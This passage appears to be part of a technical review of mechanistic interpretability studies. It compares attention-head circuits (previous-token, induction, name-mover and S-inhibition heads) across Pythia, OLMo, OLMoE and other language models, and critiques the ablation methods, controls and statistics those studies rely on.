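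Xu compared four groups of heads. Xu identified previous-token and induction heads with the usual tests, and based the other two groups on Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small. In that account, name-mover heads attend to the correct name ("Mary") and copy it, while S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated subject ("John") and reduce the name movers' attention to it. Xu chose candidates for both groups by where they attended from the end of the sentence.

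The table shows each model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, after replacing a group's outputs with averages. The random results are averages over ten draws from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
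| Random control for name movers | +3 | −10 | −1 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for S-inhibition | −4 | −7 | −11 |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, S-inhibition candidates in OLMo and name-mover candidates in OLMoE. Induction heads were the only group with a consistent effect, and they hardly mattered in any of the models. A catalogue could correctly list previous-token heads in all three models even though they are not equally important to this task.

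Some of the effects are more certain than others. Xu reports that the name-mover candidates in OLMoE had 34 times the effect of random heads, but the ratio is so high mainly because the average random effect was close to zero. The difference is about 3.4 standard deviations of the random draws, compared with about 2.7 for the S-inhibition candidates in OLMo. Xu gives no ten-draw control for the largest effect, the 82-point drop in Pythia.

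Accuracy also does not capture the full effect in OLMoE. The intact model preferred the correct name to the other name on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts it ranked some other word above both names. Removing the S-inhibition candidates barely changed accuracy but cut the gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads do contribute to the choice of name.

Xu concludes that the three models implement the task differently. The results are strong evidence that the models depend on different groups of heads, but weaker evidence that they use different methods. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small already includes previous-token heads, which supply information to later heads. Pythia could use much the same method but have no substitute for that early step.

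Backup heads create a similar problem. Wang and colleagues discovered name movers in GPT-2 small, along with backup name movers that take over when the main ones are removed. This is why the model's preference for the correct name barely changed when Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers. Ranking groups by ablation damage could therefore make name movers look unimportant even in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, removing the name-mover candidates alone raised accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition candidates reduced it by 53 points and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name.

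Because Xu selected the name-mover candidates in Pythia by attention, they may also include heads with opposite effects. Wang and colleagues found negative name movers, which attend to the same names as ordinary name movers but lower those names' logits. Checking the candidates' OV circuits would show whether this mixture explains the seven-point gain.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides evidence for more similarity, at least within the Pythia family. It reports that name-mover heads and several other types emerge after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. It also finds that the overall method for a task often stays the same even as the individual heads change. The two papers are compatible if models share a sequence of steps but differ in which steps have backups.

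### The GPT-2 model that failed

Xu states that GPT-2 small cannot do the Mary and John task, reporting 13% accuracy and a preference for the correct name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues, however, found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

The two papers almost certainly tested different models. The follow-up calls its model both "GPT-2 small" and "GPT-2 124M" without identifying the weights. Xu's earlier paper uses "GPT-2 124M" for a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from scratch on the web dataset FineWeb using nanoGPT, a small public training program. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 small on different data. Xu's statement that models first solve this task reliably at around a billion parameters therefore applies only to the models in that study. If a catalogue listed either model simply as "GPT-2 124M", readers could confuse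 the two.

### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks: giving an end year later than a start year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu added a group of five heads chosen because they attend to the relevant token. The table shows the group whose removal reduced accuracy most.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
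|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | No group above 1 point | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Self-attending candidates, −38 | Self-attending candidates, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Person's city | City heads, excluding first-token heads, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Xu emphasises that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same leading group with a similar effect. However, OLMo and OLMoE match fairly closely in the last row, where previous-token heads lead in both, with drops of 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

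One shared label in the table is also misleading, because the score behind it picked out a different behaviour in Pythia than in OLMo and OLMoE. Xu looked for heads that attend to the current token, as sequence-continuing heads do in earlier research. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE do this. In Pythia, the top candidate, L3H5, gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. It scored well because it gives even less to every other token.

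Rules for filtering a list of candidate heads may not transfer between models either. Removing Pythia's top five candidates for the city task raised accuracy, and four of them were mainly first-token heads. When Xu excluded first-token heads, the new group supported the task. In OLMo, all top five candidates were first-token heads, yet removing any one of three of them lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points. Excluding first-token heads from OLMo's list left a group with almost no effect. Xu recommends ablating each candidate individually in every model.

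OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, relied most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, though the result is clear in only two of them. In the third, the year task, the previous-token heads reduced accuracy by 6.0 points and the task-specific heads by 4.6, but the task-specific heads had a slightly larger effect on the logits. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally build on previous-token heads, but the evidence comes only from OLMoE. Xu proposes testing two others, Mixtral and DBRX.

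### Counts, shares and depth

Models have different numbers of heads, so ranking them by how many heads have a role can give a different order from ranking them by the share of heads that have it. In both pairs below, the second model has more heads with the role but a smaller share.

| Role | Model | Heads with the role | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
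| Induction | OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |
| Inference | Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 672 | 14.6% |
| Inference | Llama 3.1 8B | 139 | 1,024 | 13.6% |

The number of heads with a given role is more useful for planning an ablation, while their share of all heads is more useful for estimating how much of a model's attention serves that role. Even the share can mislead if heads differ in width between models. Pythia 1B has half as many heads as OLMoE, but each is twice as wide.

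Small counts are also sensitive to the cut-off. The induction figures use a selectivity ratio of 50 as the cut-off. At a ratio of 30, Pythia 1B has six induction heads and OLMoE still has four, so Pythia leads on both measures.

Researchers often compare the positions of heads in models of different depths by dividing each head's layer number by the last layer's number. The next table gives the result for the head with the highest previous-token ratio in each of Xu's models.

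| Model | Head | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L3H2 | 12 | 27% |
| Pythia 410M | L5H2 | 24 | 22% |
| Pythia 1B | L3H5 | 16 | 20% |
| 124M model | L6H9 | 12 | 55% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L8H10 | 16 | 53% |
| OLMo 1B | L11H10 | 16 | 73% |

The three Pythia heads are at similar relative depths, but the others are much later. A study of Pythia alone might have wrongly concluded that such heads are at similar relative depths in all models. Relative depth is also a poor guide near the start of a model. The universal heads in the Llama models are in the first two layers whether the model has 16 layers or 32, so absolute layer numbers describe them better.

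### Tokenizers and repeated testing

The same text can test heads differently in models with different tokenizers. Suppose a passage is 60 tokens long in one model and 75 in another. A head that gives one target 0.2 of its attention has a selectivity ratio of about 12 in the first model and 15 in the second, although it behaves the same way in both.

Xu used only words and numbers that are single tokens in all three models, which keeps the prompts identical but limits what they can contain. For example, Xu had to exclude years from the 1900s because all three tokenizers merge their digits. Pinier and colleagues instead chose a separate pool of single-token words for each tokenizer, so their sequences had the same structure in every model but the words could differ.

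When researchers test many heads, some will pass by luck. If each head has a 1% chance of passing when it has no real preference, and the heads are independent, a model with 128 heads has about a 72% chance of producing at least one false match. With 1,024 heads, a false match is almost certain. At that cut-off, finding "at least one such head in every model" would be weak evidence that the models share that type of head. Researchers can select heads on one set of texts and score them again on another, where those that passed by luck should mostly fail.

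The same applies to groups of heads. If a researcher tests several groups and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect will tend to be an overestimate. A fair control would also take the largest effect from several random groups. Xu compares each selected group with the average random group, which is a less strict control.

### Related models are not separate evidence

Pinier and colleagues tested 17 models: eight from the Llama family (counting a DeepSeek model built on Llama), eight from the Qwen2.5 family, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Many are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so they share most of what they learned in training.

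If all 17 models were independent, finding a profile in every one would mean, at 95% confidence, that at most about 16% of comparable models lack it. If we count them as only three independent families, that limit rises to about 63%. The true limit is probably between the two, because models of different sizes in one family usually have separate training runs. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that related models are not independent samples.

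One study measured whether attention heads that resemble human brain activity also tend to represent the abstract pattern in a sequence. The correlation was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. The average across all 17 models was 0.10, but that figure depends on how many models came from each group.

Averaging within each family before comparing families would reduce this problem. It would not separate the effects of family from those of seed, because Xu's three billion-parameter models each come from a single training run, and two runs of the same design can rely on different heads. That would require several runs of each design, to check whether models from different families differ more than models from the same family.
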